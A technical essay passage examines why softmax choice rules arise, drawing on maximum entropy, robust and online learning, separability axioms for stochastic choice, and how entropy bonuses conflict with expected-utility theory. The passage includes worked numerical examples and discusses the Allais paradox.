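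The answer is the maximum-entropy distribution. If q is softmax, then −log q(x) = log Z − βQ(x), so the expected loss is log Z minus β times the average reward. Nature cannot change the average, so the loss is the same for every behaviour with that average. With an average of 1.575, the loss is 0.83 for all four policies in the earlier table. An observer who predicts the ε-greedy probabilities instead loses 0.79 if the prediction is right, but 1.02 if the person chooses only between the two best options. No prediction can guarantee a loss below 0.83, because Nature can pick softmax behaviour, and the best prediction is then softmax, which loses 0.83.

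Log loss is well suited to measuring the length of a message in an efficient code or the growth of a gambler's money, but less suited to some other purposes. Grünwald and Dawid show that other losses lead to other entropies. If the observer's loss is the squared error of the prediction, the safest prediction is the linear policy in the table, with probabilities of 62%, 33% and 5%. *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle* (2026) proves a similar result for any continuous loss that is linear in Nature's choice and convex in the observer's. The baseline matters too, since *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You Are Looking Through* (2013) defines log loss relative to a chosen measure, which has the same role as p₀.

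Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether anyone should maximise entropy, and they warn that preparing for the worst case has its own problems. The people an observer studies are rarely trying to be hard to predict.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that the person randomises. Someone might follow a fixed rota that earns 1.575 a day on average. Softmax would still be the safest prediction for an observer who knew only that average, even though none of the person's choices were random or mistaken.

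### Where the constraint comes from

Maximum entropy gives the exponential form when the observer knows only the average reward. If the observer instead knows how often a person picks the best option, the maximum-entropy prediction spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other options, which is the ε-greedy rule. If the observer knows the average of the logarithm of value, the prediction is that people choose in proportion to a power of value. The maximum-entropy principle therefore supports softmax only if the observer has a reason to constrain average reward and nothing else.

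In practice, observers have records of choices rather than constraints, so they usually set the expected value of a quantity equal to its average in the data. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, points out that data can be turned into constraints in various other ways, and finds Jaynes's argument for the usual rule unsatisfactory. With a small sample, the rule can rule out choices that the Boltzmann model was supposed to keep possible. If someone drinks tea on the first three mornings, the rule sets the probability of tea to 100%, so the observer must treat coffee on the fourth morning as impossible.

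Inverse reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty, because an observer trying to learn the rewards cannot already know their average. Maximum-entropy IRL instead constrains the averages of observable features and treats the resulting multipliers as reward weights. Maximum entropy does not justify this interpretation. A driver who takes the motorway on eight trips out of ten may like motorways or may be following a navigation system, and the maximum-entropy prediction is the same in both cases.

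### Guarding against wrong rewards

Now suppose the uncertainty is the agent's own. It estimates that option a is worth Q(a), but the true value is Q(a) − Δ(a), where an adversary chooses the errors Δ after seeing the agent's policy p. A positive Δ means that the option is worse than the agent thinks. With a uniform distribution p₀ over the options, let the adversary choose any errors that satisfy

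Σ p₀(a) exp(βΔ(a)) ≤ 1.

Because the logarithm is concave, the average loss Σ p(a)Δ(a) can then never exceed (1/β)D(p‖p₀), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The adversary can reach this limit by setting Δ(a) = (1/β) log(p(a)/p₀(a)). The reward that a policy guarantees is therefore

Σ p(a)Q(a) − (1/β)D(p‖p₀),

and softmax maximises it.

With options worth 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, softmax guarantees 1.31. The adversary lowers the best option's value by 0.69 and raises the others by 0.31 and 1.31, so that all three are worth 1.31. Always taking the option worth 2 guarantees only 0.90, and choosing uniformly guarantees 1. But if the estimates are right, softmax averages only 1.575, while an agent that always takes the best option gets 2.

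Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove a result of this kind for entropy-regularised policies in sequential problems. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, point out an oddity in the analysis with a plain entropy bonus. Without p₀ in the constraint, the errors can only make options better than the agent thinks, so the agent's own estimates are not among the possibilities it guards against. In the example, every option would be worth 2.41. Using the divergence, as in the calculation above, removes the oddity and leaves the policy unchanged when the agent makes only one choice.

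Eysenbach and Levine also tested robustness to changes in the environment. A simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put an obstacle in the way. The policy from ordinary reinforcement learning always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, whereas the entropy-regularised policy used many routes and often got past it. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst position for the hole. When they could move it by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the entropy-regularised policy succeeded. In a navigation task, adding random noise to the ordinary policy's actions could also get it round a new obstacle, but only by making it stray into penalised areas. The entropy-regularised policy varied its movements little near those areas and more later.

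The benefit appeared only with a fairly large entropy bonus. To guarantee good performance on a reward r when the transition probabilities may change, their theorem also requires training on a different, more pessimistic reward, which includes log r and a term for the randomness of the environment. The experiments show that varied behaviour can help when something unexpected happens, especially if the agent varies its actions mainly where mistakes do little harm. But a bonus based on another measure of spread, such as 1 − Σp², would also make the agent vary its actions more where mistakes matter less, so this advantage over plain noise is not specific to Shannon entropy.

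### Other adversaries and other regularisers

The choice of adversary matters more than is apparent from the calculation. Under the constraint that leads to softmax, the adversary can make one option worse only by making another better. Someone worried about errors in a reward function might be concerned about errors that don't satisfy this constraint.

| What the adversary may do to options worth 2, 1 and 0 | Policy with the best guarantee |
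|---|---|
| Lower each value by up to 1 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Lower the values by up to 2 in total | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| Change the values at a cost of ¼ΣΔ² | 75%, 25%, 0% |
| Choose errors that satisfy the exponential constraint with β = 1 | 67%, 24%, 9% |

In the first row, the adversary can lower every value by the same amount, so randomising gives no protection. The third row gives sparsemax, which can assign an option zero probability. Brekelmans and colleagues derive the errors for a wide family of regularisers, the functions an agent subtracts from expected value to discourage extreme policies. They stress that the same policy can guard against different errors, depending on which regulariser produced it.

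One can also start with a set of possible reward functions and look for a single reward whose entropy-regularised policy is the most robust over that set. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that such a reward always exists. The proof finds the most robust policy π first and then sets the reward to log π. The same method can make any behaviour look like the pursuit of a goal, by defining the goal as that behaviour. It also doesn't make the problem easier, because finding π still requires solving the original problem.

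Sequential problems do not favour Shannon entropy either. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, replace it with any strongly convex function Ω, which roughly means one that curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The value of a state becomes

V(s) = max over p of [Σ p(a)Q(s,a) − Ω(p)].

If two estimates of the state values differ by at most d in every state, the resulting Q-values differ by at most γd, where γ is the discount factor. The penalty Ω(p) is the same for both estimates, so the new state values also differ by at most γd. Repeating the calculation shrinks any difference towards zero, so the recursion has exactly one solution. Strong convexity also makes the optimal policy unique. The soft Bellman equation shares these properties with the recursion for sparsemax and many others. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based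 Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) allows any strongly convex regulariser, even when the agent cannot fully observe the state.

### Regret against an adversary

An agent that repeatedly chooses from the same n options can learn from experience, even if an adversary sets the rewards. Suppose there are T rounds, every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the agent sees every option's reward after each round. The agent's regret is the total reward of the best single option minus the agent's own expected total.

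Any agent that doesn't randomise can do very badly. With three options, an adversary who can predict the agent's choice can give that option a reward of 0 and the other two a reward of 1 each round. After 1,000 rounds the agent has earned nothing, while the best single option has earned at least 667.

The exponential weights algorithm randomises. It keeps a running total R(a) of what each option has paid so far and chooses option a with probability proportional to exp(ηR(a)), where η is a fixed learning rate. Its regret satisfies

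regret ≤ (log n)/η + ηT/8,

and with η = √(8 log n / T), this becomes √(T log n / 2).

The proof tracks the sum W = Σ exp(ηR(a)), which starts at n and ends no lower than exp(η × the best option's total reward). A standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1 shows that log W rises in each round by at most η times the agent's expected reward, plus η²/8. Adding these increases over all rounds gives an upper limit on log W, and comparing it with the lower limit gives the bound. For three options and 1,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 23.

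This is a softmax rule, but its β grows over time. When the rule is written in terms of each option's average reward so far, β is ηt after t rounds. In the example, η is about 0.094. If one option's average is 0.1 higher than another's, the odds in its favour are 1.1 to 1 after ten rounds and about 12,000 to 1 after 1,000. The algorithm hedges when it has little evidence and nearly stops hedging as evidence accumulates. It gives no reason for an agent that knows what its options are worth to keep choosing bad ones.

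Other algorithms do about as well. An agent can add η times the latest rewards to its current probabilities and then move to the nearest valid distribution, which corresponds to a quadratic regulariser. With the best η, its regret is at most ½√((n − 1)T). For three options and 1,000 rounds, this is about 22, slightly better than the bound for exponential weights. With 1,000 options, exponential weights has a much lower bound, 59 against 500. But an agent that adds normally distributed noise to each option's running total of rewards and picks the option with the highest result also has regret that grows in proportion to √(T log n). Pitis therefore treats robustness and online learning as practical motivations for softmax that do not single it out.

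If the agent sees only the reward of the option it chose, Shannon entropy is no longer the best regulariser. The usual regret bound for exponential weights is then proportional to √(nT log n). Replacing Shannon entropy with a suitable Tsallis entropy removes the logarithm, and no algorithm can improve on the resulting √(nT) rate by more than a constant factor.

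## Consistency across separate decisions

One of Shore and Johnson's axioms requires an observer to reach the same conclusions about two independent systems whether considering them separately or together. In *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit*, Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2026) show that a similar requirement on choices leads to softmax without using entropy or assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

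### Decisions whose payoffs add

Suppose an experimenter asks a student two questions and pays her £1 for each right answer. She has four options: both wrong for nothing, either one right for £1, and both right for £2. This is a product menu, in which every option combines a choice from one decision with a choice from another, and its payoff is the sum of the two payoffs. If the experimenter paid only for getting both questions right, the student would have the same four options, but not a product menu. Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Independence of Irrelevant Decisions in Stochastic Choice*, give the example of a shopper buying soap and milk. Choosing a jacket and trousers for a suit is different, because the value of each depends on the other.

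The theorem has three conditions:

- **Decomposability.** On a product menu, the probability of a combination is the product of the probabilities with which the agent makes each choice on its own. A student who gets each question right two-thirds of the time gets both right four-ninths of the time.
- **Monotonicity.** On any menu, an option with a higher payoff is at least as likely as one with a lower payoff. Options with equal payoffs are therefore equally likely.
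- **Continuity.** A tiny change in payoffs changes the choice probabilities only slightly.

Sandomirskiy and colleagues prove that only softmax satisfies all three, with value proportional to payoff and the same β on every menu.

A payoff can also be a list of quantities, such as the revenue, time and fuel of a taxi trip, and its value is then a weighted sum of them. If each extra dollar adds 0.2 to the exponent and each extra hour subtracts 4, the driver values an hour at $20 and has a β of 0.2 per dollar.

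### How the exponential follows

A menu with payoffs of 0, 2 and 7 isn't a product menu, so decomposability does not restrict it directly. But we can combine it with two small decisions, each a choice between payoffs of 0 and 1. Let q be the probability of choosing the payoff of 1 in a small decision.

Consider two ways to earn a total of 2. The agent can take the 2 from the main menu and 0 from both small decisions, or take the 0 from the main menu and 1 from both small decisions. By monotonicity, these combinations are equally likely. By decomposability, each probability is a product, so

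P(2) × (1 − q)² = P(0) × q².

The odds of choosing a payoff of 2 over a payoff of 0 are therefore the square of the odds in a small decision. Similarly, combining the menu with seven small decisions shows that the odds of 7 against 0 are the seventh power of those odds. If we write the odds in a small decision as exp(β), each option's probability is proportional to exp(β × payoff). The same method extends this result to fractional payoffs, and continuity extends it to irrational ones.

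One probability is now enough to determine the others. Suppose the agent takes the worst option 5% of the time. That option has a weight of exp(0) = 1, so the three weights must add up to 20:

1 + exp(2β) + exp(7β) = 20.

The solution is β ≈ 0.40. The weights are then 1, 2.24 and 16.76, so the agent takes the middle option 11.2% of the time and the best option 83.8% of the time. Monotonicity alone would imply that the agent takes the best option at least 47.5% of the time, which is half of the remaining 95%.

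*A Foundation of the Boltzmann Distribution* (Sandomirskiy and Tamuz, 2023) proves a related theorem that non-interacting systems stay statistically independent only under exponential weights. This offers physicists an alternative to the maximum-entropy explanation. Caltech's *Economics Puzzle Leads to a New Understanding of a Fundamental Law* explains the idea with Sicherman dice, a pair numbered 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4. Their totals have the same probabilities as those of two ordinary dice.

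If an agent chooses a face of each die instead of rolling it, and only totals matter, it should reach any given total as often with one pair as with the other. An agent that chooses each face in proportion to its number reaches a total of 2 once in 21 × 21 = 441 tries with ordinary dice, but once in 27 × 15 = 405 with Sicherman dice. Proportional choice and softmax both satisfy IIA, but only softmax, which uses exponential weights, always gives each total the same probability with both pairs.

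### When mistakes come together

Decomposability requires mistakes in separate decisions to be independent. This is unrealistic for a student who is alert on some days and tired on others. Sandomirskiy and colleagues therefore weaken decomposability to independence of irrelevant decisions. Under this axiom, adding an unrelated decision must not change the choice probabilities in the original decision, but the choices in the two decisions may be correlated.

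With monotonicity and continuity, this weaker condition leads to a mixture of softmax rules. The agent behaves as if it drew β at random from a distribution that is the same for every menu, then applied softmax with that β to all the decisions it faces together. Economists call this rule random coefficients logit. When payoffs are lists of quantities, the random draw can also vary the agent's tastes, such as how much a driver values an hour.

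In the proof, the agent faces infinitely many copies of each decision at once. Swapping the choices in two copies of the same decision doesn't change the total payoff, so by monotonicity it doesn't change the probability either. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti then implies that the choices behave like independent draws from a distribution that is itself random. The argument about equal totals shows that this distribution is softmax for some β.

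Suppose the student is tired half the time, with β = 0, and alert the other half, with β = 1.61. She gets a £1 question right 50% of the time when tired and 83% when alert, which averages 67%. If she gets the first question right, she is probably alert, so her chance on the second rises to 71%. If she gets the first one wrong, it falls to 58%. With payoffs in money alone, Sandomirskiy and colleagues prove that no rule satisfying the three conditions can make the correlation negative. The conditions therefore exclude a student who tires herself out on one question and does worse on the next.

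The 83.8% is now only a lower bound. An agent that chooses at random 15% of the time, and otherwise has a very high β, takes the options worth 0, 2 and 7 about 5%, 5% and 90% of the time, respectively. This is almost the ε-greedy rule, which meets the weaker condition if the agent explores either in all its decisions at once or in none of them. Only continuity excludes ε-greedy choice. Since ε-greedy choice fails IIA, independence of irrelevant decisions is clearly a different requirement from IIA.

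The correlation also affects inference. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the observer multiplies the probabilities of separate choices, which is correct only if β is fixed. Suppose an observer knows that one of two drinks is worth 1 more than the other, but not which, and sees a person choose tea ten times in a row. If the person always chooses the better drink with probability two-thirds, the evidence favours tea by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If the person is instead either tired or alert, like the student, and stays that way for all ten choices, the evidence favours tea by only 166 to 1, because a tired person could choose tea every time by chance.

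### Why normally distributed noise fails

Probit, the random utility model with normally distributed shocks, can handle a product menu in two ways, and each violates one of the conditions. In one, the agent adds a separate shock to each combination and chooses the combination with the highest total. The table shows the result for a student who answers two £1 questions, when the shocks have a standard deviation of 1.

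| Rule | First question right, asked alone | Both wrong | One right | Both right | First question right, asked with the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 0.69 | 67% | 11% | 44% | 44% | 67% |
| Softmax, β random | 67% | 14% | 39% | 47% | 67% |
| Probit on the combinations | 76% | 3% | 35% | 62% | 79% |

The probit student answers the first question correctly more often when the experimenter adds an unrelated one, which violates independence of irrelevant decisions. Her mistakes are also negatively correlated, since she gets both questions right slightly less often than she would if her answers were independent.

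Alternatively, the agent may apply probit to each decision separately. This satisfies decomposability by construction but violates monotonicity. For example, the student might face one £2 question and two £1 questions. She can earn £2 by missing only the £2 question, which happens 4.5% of the time, or by missing both £1 questions, which happens 5.3% of the time. These outcomes should be equally likely because they earn the same amount.

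Large mistakes become rare too quickly under a normal distribution, as with Thurstone's model and the ranked essays. The student's odds are 3.17 to 1 on a £1 question. Softmax requires the odds on a £2 question to be the square of that, 10.1 to 1, but probit gives 11.7 to 1.

Sandomirskiy and colleagues find a case in which a combination worth 12 is less likely than one worth 9. Both have probabilities of about one in ten billion, so nobody could observe the reversal. Detecting even the difference between 4.5% and 5.3% at two standard errors would take about 7,000 rounds of three questions. The theorem therefore matters little to an economist who uses probit to predict everyday choices.

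### How demanding the conditions are

Monotonicity requires better options to be at least as likely as worse ones, so equally good options must be equally likely. On a product menu, this means that one large mistake must be exactly as likely as several small ones that cost the same in total. Suppose a woman using a keypad enters the wrong answer 5% of the time, whatever is at stake, and her slips are independent, so she satisfies decomposability. She faces one £10 question and ten £1 questions, and can earn £10 by missing only the large question or by missing all ten small ones. The first happens about 3% of the time and the second almost never, so she violates monotonicity. Her preferences are consistent and none of her decisions influences another, but the theorem excludes her because it assumes that the probability of a set of mistakes depends on their total cost.

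There is some evidence that people treat decisions separately, which economists call bracketing. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Bland (2019) in which most subjects played two games separately even when this was a mistake. This supports decomposability, or at least its weaker version, but it makes monotonicity harder to defend. People who never consider their total payoff have no obvious reason to make two combinations of mistakes equally often when both lower that total by the same amount.

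Other behaviour suggests that people don't always treat decisions separately. People who randomise as a hedge, like those in Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' model, may change one choice because of another. Limited attention can also link decisions, since someone who thinks hard about cereal may choose a shirt carelessly. Sandomirskiy and Tamuz (2024) show in *Decomposable Stochastic Choice* that small violations of separability lead only to small departures from softmax. If each joint probability is within 10% of the product of the separate ones, and choice depends on payoffs in the required way, the log-odds between any two options differ from softmax's by at most 0.2. For example, if softmax picks one of two options 73% of the time, the actual probability would be between 69% and 77%. But the 10% is a relative error and must hold on every product menu, even for combinations with a probability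 of one in a billion.

The theorem also requires β, or its distribution, to be the same in every decision. Sandomirskiy and colleagues note that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) used experimental data to reject the hypothesis that β is the same across games.

An agent that always takes the best option, and picks uniformly at random when several tie for best, satisfies decomposability and monotonicity. It violates only continuity, because making one of two tied options better by a penny raises that option's probability from 50% to 100%. Sandomirskiy and colleagues defend continuity on the grounds that people do not always choose the better option, especially when the difference is tiny. This supports using a continuous rule to describe people, but it is not a reason to design an agent that follows one.

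### Adding up payoffs and risks

The values of two payoffs may not add up to the value of receiving both, even when the decisions that produce them are unrelated. A woman with savings of £100 may be willing to take either of two independent bets that could each lose her £60, but not both, because losing both would leave her in debt. When payoffs are in money, the theorem excludes such wealth effects. Measuring payoffs in utility does not solve the problem by itself because, as Sandomirskiy and colleagues acknowledge, adding utilities from separate decisions needs its own justification. They provide one by constructing a utility scale from preferences that are already separable.

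For a risky option, the simplest approach is to use its expected payoff, but this makes the agent neutral towards risk. A more general version of the theorem allows any kind of outcome, provided there is a rule for combining outcomes from separate decisions. Choice then follows softmax over a utility that adds up under that rule. For independent, normally distributed gambles, both means and variances add, so Sandomirskiy and Tamuz obtain a utility of

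c₁ × mean + c₂ × variance,

where a negative c₂ represents dislike of risk.

This formula can give absurd results for other gambles. A 1% chance of winning £100, with nothing to lose, has a mean of 1 and a variance of 99. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = −0.1, its utility is −8.9, so the agent would usually prefer to receive nothing. In their work on games, Sandomirskiy and colleagues avoid this by requiring that an action with a clearly better distribution of payoffs be more likely. The agent then responds to a measure such as

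−(1/a) log E[exp(−aX)],

where X is the random payoff and a positive a measures risk aversion, or to a weighted average of such measures. The expression is the sure amount that someone with constant risk aversion a finds as good as the gamble. An even chance of 0 or 3 is worth 0.645 at a = 1, and two independent gambles of this kind are worth 1.29 together.

Keffert and Schweizer defend using softmax over these sure amounts to measure attitudes to risk. Separability thus supports adding noise to the sure amounts instead of to expected utility, but only for people whose risk aversion does not change with their wealth. The resulting rules still conflict with Gul and Pesendorfer's linearity axiom, a version of the independence axiom for random choice, because shrinking all differences between options makes choices noisier.

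### Duplicate options

Decomposability relates a combined decision to its separate parts. Adding a red bus to a choice between a car and a blue bus does not combine two decisions, so neither decomposability nor its weaker version directly restricts the effect. Monotonicity does restrict it, because three options with the same payoff must each have probability one third, even if β varies randomly.

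Sandomirskiy and Tamuz reply that an option's payoff may depend on the menu, since it represents how the traveller sees the option in that context. At β = 1, if the payoff of each bus falls by log 2 (about 0.69) when the second bus appears, the car stays at 50% and each bus gets 25%. Like the other remedies for duplicates, this works only because the modeller already knows which options are alike.

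Letting tastes vary randomly across people is a better solution when the options differ in more than one respect. Suppose half the travellers care strongly about privacy and half about cost, and β is high. The first group takes the car and the second splits between the buses, so the car keeps its 50% share. If the groups' preferences are weak, however, the second bus still takes some of the car's share, because each group chooses by a softmax rule.

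## The conflict between an entropy bonus and expected utility

A softmax agent often has to choose between gambles. The standard theory of how to value them comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions must rank gambles by their expected utility. An MDP uses the same rule when it averages over possible next states, but an entropy bonus violates it.

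### The axioms of expected utility

A lottery assigns a probability to each of several outcomes. The axioms concern an agent's preferences over lotteries:

- **Weak order.** The agent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences are transitive. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
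- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

The theory also assumes the reduction of compound lotteries, so only the final probabilities of the outcomes matter. A coin toss whose prize is a second coin toss for a cake is equivalent to a one-in-four chance of the cake. A coin toss that gives you the cake whichever way it lands is equivalent to getting the cake for certain.

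Under these conditions, the agent ranks lotteries by Σ p(x)u(x) for some utility function u, whose zero and unit are arbitrary. A softmax policy is a lottery over the options on the menu, so its value should be Σ π(a)Q(a), which cannot exceed the value of the best option. The entropy bonus adds (1/β)H to this, where H is the policy's entropy. At β = 1, adding worthless options to the menu lowers the policy's expected utility but raises its value with the bonus included.

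| Options on the menu | Expected payoff | Entropy | Regularised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worth 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One worth 1, one worth 0 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 1.313 |
| One worth 1, a hundred worth 0 | 0.026 | 4.606 | 4.632 |

Someone who accepts expected utility could object to the policy because the agent in the second row takes the worthless option 27% of the time. If the agent can't choose more precisely, its only defence may be that it makes mistakes. The objection to the bonus is more serious, because an agent that values the second menu at 1.313 would give up a sure payoff of 1.3 for a menu from which it earns 0.731 on average.

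A softmax agent can avoid this by valuing each menu at its expected payoff, but then, as Pitis points out, an extra option can make it worse off. The agent in a random utility model has a better defence, because its 1.313 is a true expected utility that includes the shocks, and it never randomises.

### Random choice that respects expected utility

An observer sees choices, not the values an agent puts on menus, so the conflict also needs a version that choice frequencies can reveal. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random Expected Utility*, characterise the random choices that a population of expected-utility maximisers would make. The same result covers one person who draws a new utility function on each occasion. Besides a continuity condition, there are three axioms:

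- **Monotonicity.** Adding lotteries to a menu never makes an existing one more likely.
- **Extremeness.** The agent never chooses a lottery that is a mixture of others on the menu.
- **Linearity.** Mixing every option with the same lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

Softmax satisfies monotonicity but violates the other two.

Softmax choice violates extremeness when the menu contains A, B and a coin toss between them. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers one of A and B to the other also prefers it to the toss, so nobody chooses the toss unless they are indifferent between A and B. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, the toss is worth 0.5, and a softmax agent with β = 1 chooses it 31% of the time.

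To illustrate linearity, suppose that 73% of a population prefer A to B. Everyone then chooses between two mixtures, one with a 25% chance of A and the other with a 25% chance of B, and both with a 75% chance of the same lottery C. Everyone who preferred A still prefers the mixture that contains it, so the share stays at 73%. A softmax agent with β = 1 that values A at 1 and B at 0 also starts at 73%. But C adds the same amount to both mixtures, so their values differ by only 0.25, and the agent picks the one containing A only 56% of the time.

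Other kinds of noise don't solve the problem. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* proves that a rule violates linearity whenever the probability of choosing one lottery over another depends only on their expected utilities and rises with the expected utility of the first. An agent that chooses in proportion to expected utility comes closest to satisfying linearity. If A is worth 3 and B is worth 1, this agent chooses A 75% of the time. Suppose each option is then replaced by a mixture that gives the original option with 25% probability and C otherwise. If C is worth nothing, the agent still chooses the mixture with A 75% of the time. If C is worth 3, the mixtures are worth 3 and 2.5, and the share falls to 55%.

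In the random utility model with Gumbel shocks, each lottery gets its own shock. The shock to a coin toss between A and B is therefore unrelated to the shocks to A and B, so the agent's preferences on any one occasion violate independence. This kind of noise also produces the reversals in measured risk aversion that Apesteguia and Ballester found. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) reports that these reversals persist even when the noise differs between people or menus.

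Attaching the shocks to the prizes solves this problem. A 25% chance of A then carries a quarter of A's shock, so the noise shrinks along with the difference in value, and linearity holds. If the shocks are Gumbel, choices among guaranteed prizes still follow softmax exactly. A population of expected-utility maximisers can therefore produce softmax choices over guaranteed prizes, but not over gambles with the same β. This restriction matters in an MDP with random transitions, where most actions are gambles.

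Linearity is a strict way of extending independence to random choice. Dagsvik's *Choice under Uncertainty and Bounded Rationality* proposes two probabilistic versions of independence and shows that they lead to different choice rules when combined with other axioms, including Luce's. Softmax does satisfy one weak requirement: if the agent chooses A more than half the time, it also chooses the mixture containing A more than half the time.

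People often fail even this. In the experiments that *Robust Testing* reviews, people first choose between a sure prize and a larger one that is only likely, and then between the same prizes with both probabilities scaled down. In 41% of 143 studies, the majority switched from the smaller prize to the larger one, and in 7% it switched the other way.

### When a coin toss counts for something

Suppose someone values tea at 1 and coffee at 0.9, and an even coin toss earns an entropy bonus of 0.69 at β = 1. A toss between tea and coffee is then worth 0.95 + 0.69 = 1.64. A toss that gives tea either way is equivalent to tea by reduction of compound lotteries, so it is worth 1. Mixing each drink with tea therefore reverses their ranking, which violates independence. But if the toss earns the bonus even when both sides give tea, the second toss is worth 1.69 and the original ranking is preserved.

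*Procedural Mixture Spaces* (Rommeswinkel, 2019) builds a theorem on this idea. It keeps weak order, continuity and independence, but splits the reduction of compound lotteries into two rules, keeping associativity and dropping reducibility. Associativity allows the stages of a lottery to be rearranged if the final probabilities stay the same. Reducibility makes a mixture of an outcome with itself identical to that outcome.

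Preferences then satisfy the axioms exactly when some continuous utility function U gives a mixture of a and b, with probabilities μ and 1 − μ, the value

μ^r U(a) + (1 − μ)^r U(b) + qH_r(μ).

Here q can be any number and r any positive number. If r = 1, H_r is the Shannon entropy, −μ log μ − (1 − μ) log(1 − μ), and the value is expected utility plus q times entropy. For any other r, H_r is 1 − μ^r − (1 − μ)^r, and the formula also distorts the probabilities by raising them to the power r.

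The bonus takes the form of entropy because of associativity. A lottery with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% can be run in two stages, starting with either whether the 50% outcome occurs or whether a particular one of the 25% outcomes occurs. Associativity requires the total bonus to be the same either way, with the second stage's bonus weighted by the probability of reaching that stage.

| Bonus for each stage | Weight on the second stage | 50% outcome settled first | 25% outcome settled first |
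|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | Its probability | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 1 − μ² − (1 − μ)² | Its probability | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1 − μ² − (1 − μ)² | Its probability squared | 0.625 | 0.625 |

With undistorted probabilities, only Shannon entropy passes this test for every lottery.

Rommeswinkel calls the second kind of entropy Rényi entropy, but the printed formula is the Tsallis form, up to a constant factor. The entropy term is also less of a bonus than it appears, because subtracting q from every utility cancels it and leaves only the utilities weighted by the distorted probabilities.

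When the agent chooses the probabilities itself, its policy depends on r. With r = 1 and a positive q, it maximises expected utility plus an entropy bonus, which gives softmax with β = 1/q. With r below 1, and utilities that are positive after subtracting q, it chooses each option with probability proportional to this adjusted utility raised to the power 1/(1 − r). At r = ½, for example, an option with twice the adjusted utility is four times as likely. Like Luce's axiom, the theorem therefore leaves open whether choice probabilities follow an exponential or a power of value.

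The theorem doesn't require q to be positive either, and Rommeswinkel's application uses a negative q. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices. The first is between 100 million for certain (A) and a lottery (B) that pays 500 million with probability 10%, 100 million with probability 89% and nothing with probability 1%. The second is between an 11% chance of 100 million (C) and a 10% chance of 500 million (D). Many people prefer A to B and D to C. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, because the difference in expected utility between B and A must equal the difference between D and C.

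A dislike of entropy can explain both choices. The numbers below are based on assumed utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for 100 million and 1.5 for 500 million.

| Lottery | Expected utility | Entropy | Value with q = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.04 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

Entropy counts heavily against B, because A has none, but hardly affects the choice between C and D.

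An agent that dislikes entropy in this way never randomises when it can choose an option outright, because any mixture is worth less than the best option in it. The Allais choices are therefore evidence for an entropy penalty, whereas softmax requires an entropy bonus. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues explain how, in a special case of their model, agents can both favour certainty and choose randomly, but their agents randomise to hedge rather than to increase entropy.

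### The utility of gambling

Economists have long discussed the utility of gambling, the idea that people like or dislike risk for its own sake. In 1976 J. R. Meginniss modified expected utility to include this preference and arrived at an entropy term. *On the Utility of Gambling* weakens some of his stronger assumptions. Like Rommeswinkel's proof, it uses equations about how gambles break down into stages.

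Almost fifty years after his choice axiom, Luce returned to the subject with Ng and colleagues in *Utility of gambling II* (2008). They consider gambles with known probabilities and add an operation called joint receipt, which means getting two things at once. They link it to gambles through one of two assumptions. Under segregation, receiving £5 along with a gamble between a prize and nothing is as good as a gamble between the prize plus £5 and £5 alone. Under duplex decomposition, a gamble between a gain and a loss is as good as receiving two independent gambles together, one between the gain and nothing and the other between the loss and nothing.

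Combined with the other axioms, either assumption leads to a weighted utility term plus an entropy term. This formula can fit the Allais choices and most of the data from a series of experiments by Michael Birnbaum and his associates. For gambles on events without known probabilities, *Utility of gambling I* (2008) derives a more general extra term that depends on the events and the weights the person gives them.

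These theories don't lead to the soft Bellman equation, because they assign the same value to randomness whether it comes from the agent's choices or from chance. An agent with a positive q earns a bonus for tossing a fair coin, as it would if it maximised the entropy of whole trajectories instead of causal entropy. Defending the soft Bellman equation requires a reason to reward only the agent's own randomising, which is why Pitis proposes separating chance from choice.

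### Can others exploit an agent that values randomness?

In *The Theory of Games*, von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that a specific utility of gambling could not be "formulated free of contradiction on this level". In *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004) suggest that von Neumann and Morgenstern may have foreseen a conflict with stochastic dominance, which requires that replacing a possible outcome with a better one always improve a gamble. Diecidue and colleagues prove that a utility of gambling violates stochastic dominance in a model where people value sure outcomes with one utility function and all risky ones with another.

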